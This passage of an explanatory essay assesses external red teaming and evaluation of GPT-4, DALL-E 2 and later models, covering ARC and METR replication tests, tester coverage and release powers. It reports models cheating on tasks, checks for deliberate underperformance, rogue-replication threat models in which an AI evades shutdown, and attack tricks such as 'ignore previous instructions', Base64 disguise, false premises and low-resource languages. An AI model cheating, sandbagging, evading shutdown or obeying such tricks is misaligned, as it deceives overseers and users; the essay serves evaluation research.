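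Fine-tuning might also have given ARC better evidence that GPT-4 lacked some necessary ability. Barnes told Filan that she would find it more reassuring if a model still couldn't make the key decisions in a task, such as whether a strategy was promising or whether to start again, after researchers had trained it on them. That would suggest a real limit, whereas a failed prompt may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. She added that models usually learn such things once researchers have collected enough examples, and that there is no good evidence of upper bounds on ability.

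The test therefore shows only that ARC could not get several pre-release versions of GPT-4 to replicate by prompting them and connecting them to a simple program. OpenAI wrote in the card that no one could reliably judge GPT-4-launch, the final version, until ARC had tested it and done its own fine-tuning. But in the card's overview, OpenAI had already reported that "the current model" was probably not yet capable of replicating by itself. "Probably" is a fair hedge, but someone who read only the overview would not have learned that ARC had never tested the current model.

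### What the follow-up found

ARC's team did test GPT-4-launch later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four AI agents built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team tested whether the agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties. GPT-4-launch completed three more of the tasks than GPT-4-early, so the missing access had made a difference, in the direction that OpenAI had warned about.

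Despite the extra tasks, Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get these models, including GPT-4, close to self-replicating without fine-tuning them. They found that prompts and the surrounding software significantly affected what an agent could do, and they saw many ways to improve the ones they had used. The follow-up tested the released model, which was the first of the two conditions in OpenAI's card, but its reassurance still did not cover fine-tuned models.

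Later experience fits the original result fairly well. Before GPT-4's release, the team had forecast how quickly the public would get the model to do things the team had not. Barnes said in 2024 that the public had surpassed them by less than they expected. People had found no single trick that transformed GPT-4, although it kept improving as OpenAI trained it further. So the guess in the card was probably right, but it rested on GPT-4's general unreliability and the difficulty of replication as well as on ARC's test. The pilot might have missed a model that was only just capable of replicating.

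### Why METR says it was not an audit

ARC's evaluation team became a separate non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023. To correct some confusion about its role, METR later said that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

METR gave three reasons. The work took place under a confidentiality agreement, so the team had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release. The team also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

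Money seems to have been less of a problem. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the work on GPT-4 and Claude among its evaluations and states that METR accepts no payment for them. METR is funded by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. That access makes METR somewhat dependent on developers, who can decline to invite back an evaluator whose conclusions they dislike.

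Defenders can reply that running a pilot was reasonable. In 2022 hardly anyone had tried to measure whether a language model could survive on its own, and someone had to find out which tasks worked. OpenAI called the result preliminary, explained what ARC could not do and named the experiments that should come next. A company interested only in reassurance could have published just the negative result. ARC's test might also have caught a serious danger, because if an early version had succeeded, that would have been alarming whatever the final version could do.

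This is a good defence of ARC's honesty, and mostly of OpenAI's. It supports less well the claim that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for self-replication before releasing it. The model went on sale before the experiments that OpenAI considered necessary for a reliable judgement had been done. Labelling the test as preliminary helped careful readers see how little was known, but it was no substitute for those experiments.

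### What METR could reach in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, for two dangers. One was AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades attempts to shut it down. This second threat model is nearly the same as the one ARC used for GPT-4, so the two assessments make a useful comparison.

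| | GPT-4, before March 2023 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Several early versions, but not the released one | An early version, then the final one three days later |
| Fine-tuning by the testers | None | None mentioned |
| Information from the developer | No written assurances published | Written answers about training, elicitation and internal use |
| Control over publication | Confidentiality agreement, with no right to disclose findings | Confidentiality agreement, with METR's own report subject to OpenAI's approval |

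METR gave the model software tasks instead of staging a replication attempt. It had timed skilled people on most of the tasks, and it estimated that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours. METR then projected the trend six months ahead on pessimistic assumptions and got about 13 and a half hours. It judged that even a model that could do 20-hour tasks half the time would be too unreliable to replicate in the real world, where it would have to hide from police and fraud investigators.

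METR also published how its estimate changed under different assumptions. It had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a task. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Also removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. OpenAI had published no comparable figures for ARC's test, so readers in 2023 could not judge how much room for error the test had.

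The written assurances dealt with something that better access to a model cannot fix, which is that outsiders don't know what the developer knows. OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically

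The last of these would have been valuable to ARC, which had to guess how much better GPT-4 might do when used by people with more practice. METR had not independently verified the assurances and assumed they were true. They are still better than no assurances, because a company takes a bigger risk by giving a false written answer to a specific question than by saying nothing when nobody asks.

The timetable was tight. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the final version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR could see the model's reasoning, but it examined only 81 transcripts of that reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance or other misbehavior. It found no sign of deliberate underperformance, and called the sample very limited.

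In June 2026 METR (2026) got still more from OpenAI for its assessment of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual safeguards. Such a version is useful because a refusal can look like an inability. But Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. The model's 50% mark was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

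In both cases OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". When METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it had ten business days of access to the model, and the terms let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026).

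In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that "auditing" is the right word even now. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. On this view, more access would have made ARC's test of GPT-4 much better, but it still wouldn't have been an audit because there was no agreed standard to audit against.

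Some questions require access to the company as well as the model. METR wanted to know whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's internal monitoring, and concluded that no ordinary test before release could answer that. Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Wider access does not guarantee that evaluators can publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

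## How much of the risk was covered

The critics' second premise is about coverage, the share of relevant risks, users, languages and uses that a test examines. Nobody can calculate that share for GPT-4, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can do harm. But it is possible to see where the testers looked, and they covered the kinds of harm much better than the people, languages and situations that harm might involve.

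### Harms

OpenAI's list of a dozen areas was broad for a group of about fifty people, and it included gradual problems such as job losses as well as dangerous answers. The system card left out GPT-4's image features, which outsiders tested later, and the effects of customers fine-tuning the model. The work on bias focused more on how GPT-4 portrayed groups of people than on whether it would treat those groups unfairly when helping to allocate opportunities or resources. OpenAI wrote that such uses would need careful evaluation.

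Testers can't detect some harms by reading one answer at a time. OpenAI gave the example of several banks relying on GPT-4 to think about risks in the economy. If the banks all get similar advice, they may all make the same mistake at once, even though each answer on its own would look sensible to a tester.

### Testers

OpenAI's experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and tended to have a university education or industry experience. OpenAI thought its choice of experts had probably affected how they probed the model's politics and values, and that it favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

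Murgia names 14 of the testers. Nine were in the United States, two in Spain and one in the United Kingdom. Roya Pakzad's affiliation was listed as both American and Iranian, and Boru Gollo, in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

The narrow recruiting did little damage to the weapons tests but a good deal to the tests of hate speech, bias and propaganda. A chemist in Rochester and a chemist in Lagos would probably recognise the same dangerous compound. They might disagree about which joke is an ethnic slur or which rumour could start a riot, and one lawyer in Nairobi can't judge that for all of Africa.

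### Languages

OpenAI's safety work was mostly in English and, by its own account, US-centric. The company had some evidence that its mitigations carried over to other languages, but it expected mistakes, such as a filter labelling a text hateful when people in another culture would not see it that way.

Pakzad's finding that GPT-4 made up more in Farsi suggests that the gap mattered, and the problem was not limited to Farsi. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the 2023 DEF CON event, describes a similar test by Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student at MIT. He gave the models the same prompts in English and in German, his native language, and found them more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German. German is much better represented online than Farsi, so the models may well do worse in smaller languages.

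The problem continued after GPT-4. IMDA (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, compared attempts at the same task in English and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, during a red-teaming challenge. The English attempt succeeded only after 1.09 hours, 58 techniques and an argument about the model's own instructions. In Khmer, the first simple question worked. This comparison covers one task and does not measure a failure rate, but a tester working only in English would have thought the model hard to break.

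Organisers have since recruited more widely. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes work with Sub-Saharan African communities to find harmful results from image generators. These projects show that broad recruitment is practical for a public event. Recruiting hundreds of people to test a secret model in 2022 would have been harder, but OpenAI could have found more than one African tester without recruiting on that scale.

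### Conditions of use

GPT-4's testers were looking for faults, while ordinary users have other purposes. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could help people commit crimes and had also tested defence systems, told Murgia that things behave differently "in the real environment". She wanted a public register of incidents, like the ones for consumer fraud, so that testing would continue after release.

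Overreliance, in which people stop checking the model's answers because it is usually right, is hard for expert red teamers to detect. OpenAI's early studies suggested that even GPT-4's habit of hedging could make it worse, because users came to trust a model that seemed cautious. A sceptical expert who spends 10 to 40 hours with the model is unlikely to develop that trust.

CSET similarly criticizes red teaming in general because testers usually examine a model by itself. How much a model helps someone attack a computer network depends on that person's skill, on how they use the model and on the network. Testers may learn about the first two by testing the model alone, but not about the network. An app that connects a model to a search engine can also fail in ways that neither part would alone. Andrew White's chemistry experiment was an exception in the GPT-4 exercise because he tested the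 model together with its tools. CSET suggests that developers supplement red teaming with limited trial releases, as OpenAI had done with the DALL-E 2 preview, to learn how people actually use a system.

### What a perfect result could have shown

Even if the testers had found no failures, many could still have occurred after release. Suppose the fifty experts who tested GPT-4 spent a combined 2,000 hours on it, the top of the estimated range of 500 to 2,000, and wrote ten prompts an hour, for a total of 20,000. OpenAI published no total, so this number is only an illustration. Suppose also that each prompt was an independent, random example of what the public would later ask, and that GPT-4 handled every one safely.

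If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^20,000. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/20,000, or 0.015%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.015%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers.

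Now suppose that the public sends the model ten million prompts a day, another illustrative number. At the upper bound, the model would fail on 1,500 of them every day, though the real number could be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million safe answers, which would take them 3 million hours.

Real testers would learn less than this from 20,000 prompts, because one person's prompts are not independent. If a tester never thinks of disguising a request in Base64, none of their 400 prompts will test for it. A cautious analyst might therefore count each tester as a single observation. If all fifty had found nothing, the upper bound would be about 6%, meaning that up to 6% of similar people might still find a failure. OpenAI's results were worse than in this example, because GPT-4's testers found many failures.

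Red teamers also don't choose prompts at random. If a skilled chemist tries for forty hours and fails to get a recipe for a poison, ordinary users are unlikely to get one by accident, so a clean result is more reassuring on that subject than the formula implies. Likewise, a high failure rate on hostile prompts overstates how often the model will fail for ordinary users.

If the red teamers found no problems, that is no evidence that the model was safe on subjects they never tried. A large random sample of users' questions would include some in Khmer and some from people with eating disorders, roughly in proportion to how often such people used the model. A group of fifty experts might include no such people. Attackers also differ from a random sample, because someone who finds a prompt that works can repeat it or publish it. A weakness that one prompt in a million would expose may then be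 exploited routinely.

The calculation also counts all failures equally, though a single usable set of instructions for a nerve agent could be a catastrophe and fifteen hundred rude jokes a day would be a nuisance. When even one failure is too many, no practical number of prompts can show that failures are rare enough. It makes more sense in such cases to test whether the model has the dangerous ability at all.

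### Anthropic's crowd workers

One obvious remedy is to use more people, which Anthropic had tried before OpenAI's experts began testing GPT-4. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected its 38,961 attacks. It hired most of the 324 workers, all in the United States, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation and gave them a short list of sample topics but no definition of harm. After each message, they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

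The scale allowed comparisons that fifty experts would have struggled to make. Workers attacked models of three sizes with four kinds of safety treatment, without knowing which model they were attacking. Models trained with human feedback (RLHF) became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no clear trend with size.

Coverage was much less impressive. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. They were paid by the task, so some of them used templates, repeatedly asking for an insulting term and changing only the group it described and its first letter. In a sample of 1,000 attacks that reviewers labelled by subject, discrimination and hate speech were the most common. Self-harm, terrorism and human trafficking came up less often.

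Workers seem to have favoured attacks that were easy to attempt, even when others worked better. Requests for advice on committing violence succeeded more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. Anthropic also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for disturbing subjects, which was decent but probably reduced testing of the worst material.

Ganguli and colleagues openly acknowledged gaps in the crowd's testing. The researchers found no attacks that asked for malicious software, although the models' training data included computer code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found that they could get offensive answers by asking a model to play an evil character, but the crowd's data did not contain the kinds of attack that had worked for them. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, but the researchers did not know whether those workers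 could tell a correct recipe from a useless one.

Like OpenAI's experts, the crowd was also well educated. About two-thirds of the 115 workers who answered a survey had at least a college degree, twice the national proportion. So having six times as many testers as OpenAI greatly increased the number of attempts but did not increase variety as much.

### The public event at DEF CON

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event did more to control what people tried. The Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The 2,244 participants included students from 18 states. If each took one 50-minute turn, they spent about 1,870 hours in total. That is close to the upper estimate for GPT-4's experts, but it was spread over about 45 times as many people.

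Sven Cattell, one of the organisers, explains the design in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. The organisers first planned to test image generators, but dropped images because disturbing pictures affect people more than text does. They chose a competition with points so that novices and experienced hackers could each find something at their level. Companies agreed to take part on condition that participants would not know whose model they were attacking and that the organisers would wait six months before disclosing the flaws.

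According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them as successes, of which 2,702 (about 42%) were accepted. ITPro Today gives the acceptance rates for some of the challenges.

| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get the model to do mathematics wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Get it to assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
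| Get it to invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Show it overcorrecting for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| Get it to call one group less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Get it to excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages don't show how often a model would fail in normal use, because participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. The figures do suggest that developers had been more successful at preventing offensive statements than false ones.

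One familiar trick, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, failed in all 580 attempts. By the same formula as before, the trick might still work about once in 200 tries if the attempts had been independent and representative.

Asking a question with a false assumption worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron affected the world economy, and the model described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore. Qatar is not a significant producer. In their findings, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the organisers warn that innocent users can do the same by accident. People tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions, and it may give them the answer they want to hear. OpenAI had already noted this tendency in GPT-4, but the event showed how easily people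 without technical skill could trigger it.

The event was still narrow in other respects. None of the 21 challenges concerned chemical or biological weapons, and only 414 conversations, or 2.4%, were for the challenge of getting a model to do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English. Hiding the companies' names also made the results harder to use. OODA Loop reports that some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. A reader can't tell from the published totals how GPT-4 did.

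Later events have been far larger. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute and counted 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. That averages more than 80,000 attempts per model, four times the number in the worked example. But the attempts targeted 44 specified behaviours, so the extra attempts improved the measurements of those 44 and gave little information about anything else.

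### Whose values define harm

Measuring coverage requires deciding what counts as harm. At DEF CON, one participant got a model to generate a statement that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this was a failure. Some read it as praise for a useful job. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that it ranked people, since who gets to be a doctor "is not decided randomly". At an earlier trial at Howard University, Cattell could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background.

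Three reviewers in Anthropic's study read samples of the attacks and disagreed about which had succeeded, and hiring more testers will not settle that disagreement. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was 0.32, or at most 0.55 when they only had to answer yes or no.

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that AI companies are repeating the history of social media. Platforms first relied on their own engineers to decide which posts to remove, and the engineers often underestimated the harm done to women and minorities. AI companies have likewise drawn up their own lists of harms and seldom explain how they chose them. One of the paper's examples is OpenAI, which started with a guess about the highest risks and adjusted as it went.

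In their essay, they argue from earlier research on content moderation and did not study the GPT-4 exercise itself. They describe its experts as coming mainly from trust and safety and from cybersecurity, a narrower range than OpenAI's own list of fields. They also don't think recruiting more diverse volunteers is a complete answer. Asking people from marginalised groups to spend time showing how a model insults them can become exploitative, and the company still decides what to do with the results.

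*Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) had raised a similar concern a week after DEF CON. The organisers had matched their challenges to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including privacy and protection from discrimination. Singh and colleagues argued that red teaming could contribute only to the principle of safe and effective systems. For example, finding that a model reveals a credit card number does not give anyone a legal right to privacy.

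*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 Data & Society report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. The researchers ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". People at such events can attack a finished system but have no say in whether a company should build it or what it should be for. Singh and colleagues want the public involved earlier, and they want testers to examine the company as well as the model. Investigations of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger have often found the causes in an organisation's normal routines, which testers cannot examine by prompting a model.

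This is a strong case against letting a company define harm alone, but it applies less to tests for extreme dangers. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help someone make a nerve agent, whoever defines harm. Gillespie and colleagues complain that many red teams worry more about "ungrounded, existential risks" than about current problems. People who take those risks seriously would say that this complaint is also a value judgement about what to cover.

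### Whether anyone promised completeness

Defenders can fairly reply that the labs never promised red teaming would find everything. OpenAI wrote that the expert testing was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Ganguli and colleagues expected their data to be incomplete because the possible harms of a general-purpose model are unknown and unlimited. Every test fails if critics require complete coverage, so that standard can't distinguish a careful exercise from a careless one.

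The reply is much weaker for gaps that a developer knows about and could reduce. At $100 an hour, ten more testers working 40 hours each in other languages would have cost OpenAI $40,000. The company could also have machine-translated its automated tests for forbidden content, as it did with an academic exam, and published the refusal rates, though the translations would have been imperfect. The premise therefore holds for GPT-4, and the shortage of testing in other languages is the hardest gap to excuse.

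The organisers of DEF CON's 2024 event limited the scope of testing differently, by asking hackers to check what a developer had told the public about its model. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned cash for showing that its documentation needed to say more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. The testers did not have to cover every possible harm, but the method works only if the developer's claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

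## Whether results could delay or stop a release

The critics' third premise is that OpenAI had not committed in advance to act on a bad result. How much this matters depends on whether testers could advise the developer, publish their findings or block the release. If testers can only advise, the developer can learn of a hazard and do nothing. If they can publish, customers and regulators also learn of the hazard, which puts more pressure on the developer to act. If they can block the release, the model stays off the market until the developer has dealt with the hazard.

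The outside testers of DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 could advise OpenAI, but the company has never said that any of them could block a release. Many of them also talked to reporters, but Murgia's interviews with the GPT-4 testers appeared a month after the model's launch. ARC had no right to disclose its findings.

### Faces in DALL-E 2

Several DALL-E 2 testers told *WIRED* that they had advised OpenAI to release the system without the ability to generate faces. OpenAI kept the ability but asked users not to share realistic images that included faces during the preview that opened in April 2022. The rule depended on users obeying it, although OpenAI wrote in May that it believed the rule had limited harm.

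OpenAI relaxed its restrictions on faces over the next few months (Vice, *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*; OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*; Silicon Republic, *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces*, 2022).

| Stage in 2022 | What users could do with realistic faces |
|---|---|
| Preview, from April | Generate them, but not share them |
| Preview, mid-year | Share faces of people who did not exist; the system rejected uploaded faces and requests for any public figure |
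| Beta release, July | The same, with added techniques to stop the system producing the faces of real people |
| 20 September | Upload and edit photographs of real people |

OpenAI's reasons for these changes don't match very well. In May, it linked the rule against sharing to the biases that DALL-E 2 had picked up from its training data. When it lifted the rule, it cited two new safeguards against deceptive images. One of them, blocking pictures of celebrities, doesn't stop the system from drawing lawyers as men and flight attendants as women. OpenAI announced its technique for generating more varied images of people only after it had lifted the rule.

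OpenAI may have had good reasons for rejecting the advice. Crude restrictions can cause new problems, as OpenAI found when it filtered sexual images out of the training data and the system began drawing fewer women overall. A system that couldn't draw faces would also have been useless for many harmless purposes. But OpenAI did not publish the advice or its reasons for rejecting it, so the public learned about the disagreement from the testers.

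According to Vox, OpenAI did follow one of the same red team's main recommendations, which was to limit the first release to trusted users. About 400 people got access at first, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and only for non-commercial use. By contrast, OpenAI had let some companies use GPT-3 commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. The red team may not deserve all the credit for the change, because a year earlier an OpenAI policy researcher, Sandhini Agarwal, had told Vox that the company might do things differently with future models.

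The limit didn't last long. In May, OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week, and by late September, when it dropped the waiting list, DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The company said it would admit people faster as it gained confidence, and it published some evidence for that confidence. By May, its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images, and reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000 images. But OpenAI never said what rate would have made it slow down. The testers' advice did lead OpenAI to stage access, but the staging wasn't binding.

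### The forecast about a six-month delay

OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push its rivals to hurry and that safety standards would fall as a result. It recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial form of the release would affect this rush. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce it, as would publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3.

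OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It didn't say what planned release date the forecasters had in mind, but if that date was close to the actual one, another six months would have delayed the release until mid-September. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it was concerned about racing, but it didn't explain why it decided against six more.

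This is weaker evidence for the critics than it may seem. The forecasters predicted one effect of a delay, but OpenAI didn't report that they recommended a delay, or publish the size of the predicted effect. A delay would also have had drawbacks that the forecasters weren't asked to weigh, such as keeping a useful product from the public. And a company that cared only about its reputation could have left the forecast out of the card.

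A footnote on the same page as the forecast gives the critics better support. It quotes OpenAI's charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The promise is vague, but it shows that OpenAI could commit to act against its competitive interests under a stated condition. It published no comparable condition for GPT-4, such as a test result that would postpone the launch.

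### Labenz's questions and his removal

In The Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz recalls asking OpenAI whether it had established preconditions for the model's release, and what would happen if more powerful models still couldn't be controlled. Staff said they couldn't discuss that, but assured him that he was not testing the final version and that they had a plan, which they couldn't describe. OpenAI may have had release criteria that it kept from testers, as it kept most of its plans, but outsiders couldn't hold it to criteria they had never seen.

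Labenz told OpenAI that he supported the launch of GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the harm. But he worried that the model's abilities seemed to be growing faster than OpenAI's means of controlling them, which could make the next generation too dangerous to release. When staff would tell him nothing more, he said he felt obliged to tell someone more senior.

Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who referred him to the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI. The board had far more power than any tester and could dismiss the chief executive, as it briefly did in November 2023. But the board member he spoke to had only seen a demonstration of GPT-4, while Labenz, a customer, had been using it for more than two months.

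Another tester told OpenAI about these conversations. Staff then removed Labenz from the red team on a video call, saying they had heard he was talking to people outside the company. The board member investigated, and the staff told her that he could not be trusted. She wrote to him that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

OpenAI had a defensible reason for removing Labenz, because he had discussed an unannounced model with outsiders. Labenz thinks the tester who reported him feared that news of such a powerful system would speed up the race to build others. But testers had no protected way to reach the people who could stop a release. Labenz had already raised the matter with the staff who ran the exercise, and they had told him it was outside the programme's scope. The board member he then approached relied partly on those same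 staff to judge his credibility.

His opinion of OpenAI later improved. Weeks after his removal, the company launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and he thought it was sensibly trying out its safeguards on a weaker model first. In 2023 he welcomed OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to a new safety team, and its White House commitment to independent audits of model behaviour, which he had argued for in his red-team report. That November he wrote that OpenAI had made a slow start but had since "earned a lot of trust", though he still thought it had never got GPT-4 fully under control.

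OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered his account in public. The only reply on record is one he reports himself in the conversation rebroadcast by 80,000 Hours. After ChatGPT launched, he warned the company that showing testers alarming behaviour while telling them nothing about its plans could radicalise some of them. OpenAI acknowledged the point and told him it had learned a lot from the first programme and would do some things differently.

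### GPT-4 in Bing

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened a limited preview of a new chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, saying only that it ran on a next-generation OpenAI model. On 14 March, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it for the past five weeks. OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 on 10 March, a month after the preview began.

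Microsoft's own red team had tested Bing Chat, and the version of GPT-4 in Bing differed from the one OpenAI launched. But OpenAI could no longer keep every form of GPT-4 from the public while it finished its tests. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. On 17 February, within ten days of the chatbot's release, Microsoft responded to users' complaints and bad press by limiting conversations to five turns.

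An earlier test in India raises a more serious question about whether safety reviewers could block a release. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve powerful models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology, but later acknowledged that it had included an early version of GPT-4 in small tests in India and other countries without the board's prior review.

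A body with the power to block a release therefore existed, though it included no outside testers. In this case it could not use that power because nobody asked for its approval, and nobody enforced the rule requiring them to ask.

### Why "no release was stopped" proves little

No developer withheld its model in the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared. This does not show that red teaming had no consequences, although critics sometimes argue that it does. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 new models have a serious hazard and testers find it in 6. Developers can fix 4 of those, but the other 2 have no adequate fix. Testing would then lead to four fixes, and developers would have reason to withhold only 2 of the 100 models.

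Advice is enough for the four fixable models if the developer acts on it. The two that can't be fixed would require a delayed or cancelled release, and the power to block a release wouldn't help with the four hazards that the testers missed. So even developers fully prepared to stop a release would do so for only two models in 100. The chance of no stopped release in six exercises would be 0.98^6, or about 89%. We would therefore expect all six models to be released whether the developers were responsible or reckless.

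Whether a developer was bound to act on a test result depends on what it had promised beforehand. How often it changed its plans doesn't settle this, because a developer may change its plans often without having promised to, or may have a strict rule that no result has yet triggered. The best evidence on what OpenAI promised is that it published no release criteria for either model and wouldn't discuss any with Labenz.

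Red teaming had several consequences in the looser sense, both before and after the releases. The clearest is staged access to DALL-E 2, which the testers suggested and OpenAI adopted. OpenAI also changed GPT-4's behavior, partly using the testers' prompts.

The seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its launch are more ambiguous. OpenAI used some of that time for safety work, but it was also preparing a product. When it gave Labenz's company access in August 2022, it encouraged the customers in the preview to explore new features and products. Nobody has shown that a particular finding lengthened the seven months. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's image features from the wider public until September 2023, but it did not attribute that delay to a bad test result.

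Testing GPT-4 early gave the findings a better chance of being acted on. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, fixing a serious problem is expensive and the launch date may already be set. GPT-4's testers had access while OpenAI could still retrain the model. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. In this respect, GPT-4's testing was better than some later exercises.

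The argument for binding consequences is that companies are least likely to act on test results voluntarily when doing so would hurt them most. Adding refusals to a model is a small burden for a company, but postponing a launch may let a rival get ahead. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers there were eager to release DALL-E 2 "because they were seeing that others were catching up". A promise made before the tests to act on their results would have been valuable in that situation.

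OpenAI has since shown that it can delay a release. It created a safety and security committee in 2024, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, later testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used this power. The committee is part of OpenAI, and outside testers can influence it only through their findings.

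### Selection, pay and access

Testers who can only advise need to be willing to give unwelcome advice. OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers, paid most of the ones Murgia interviewed, and decided who could see the model. Each of these powers could discourage criticism, though probably not equally.

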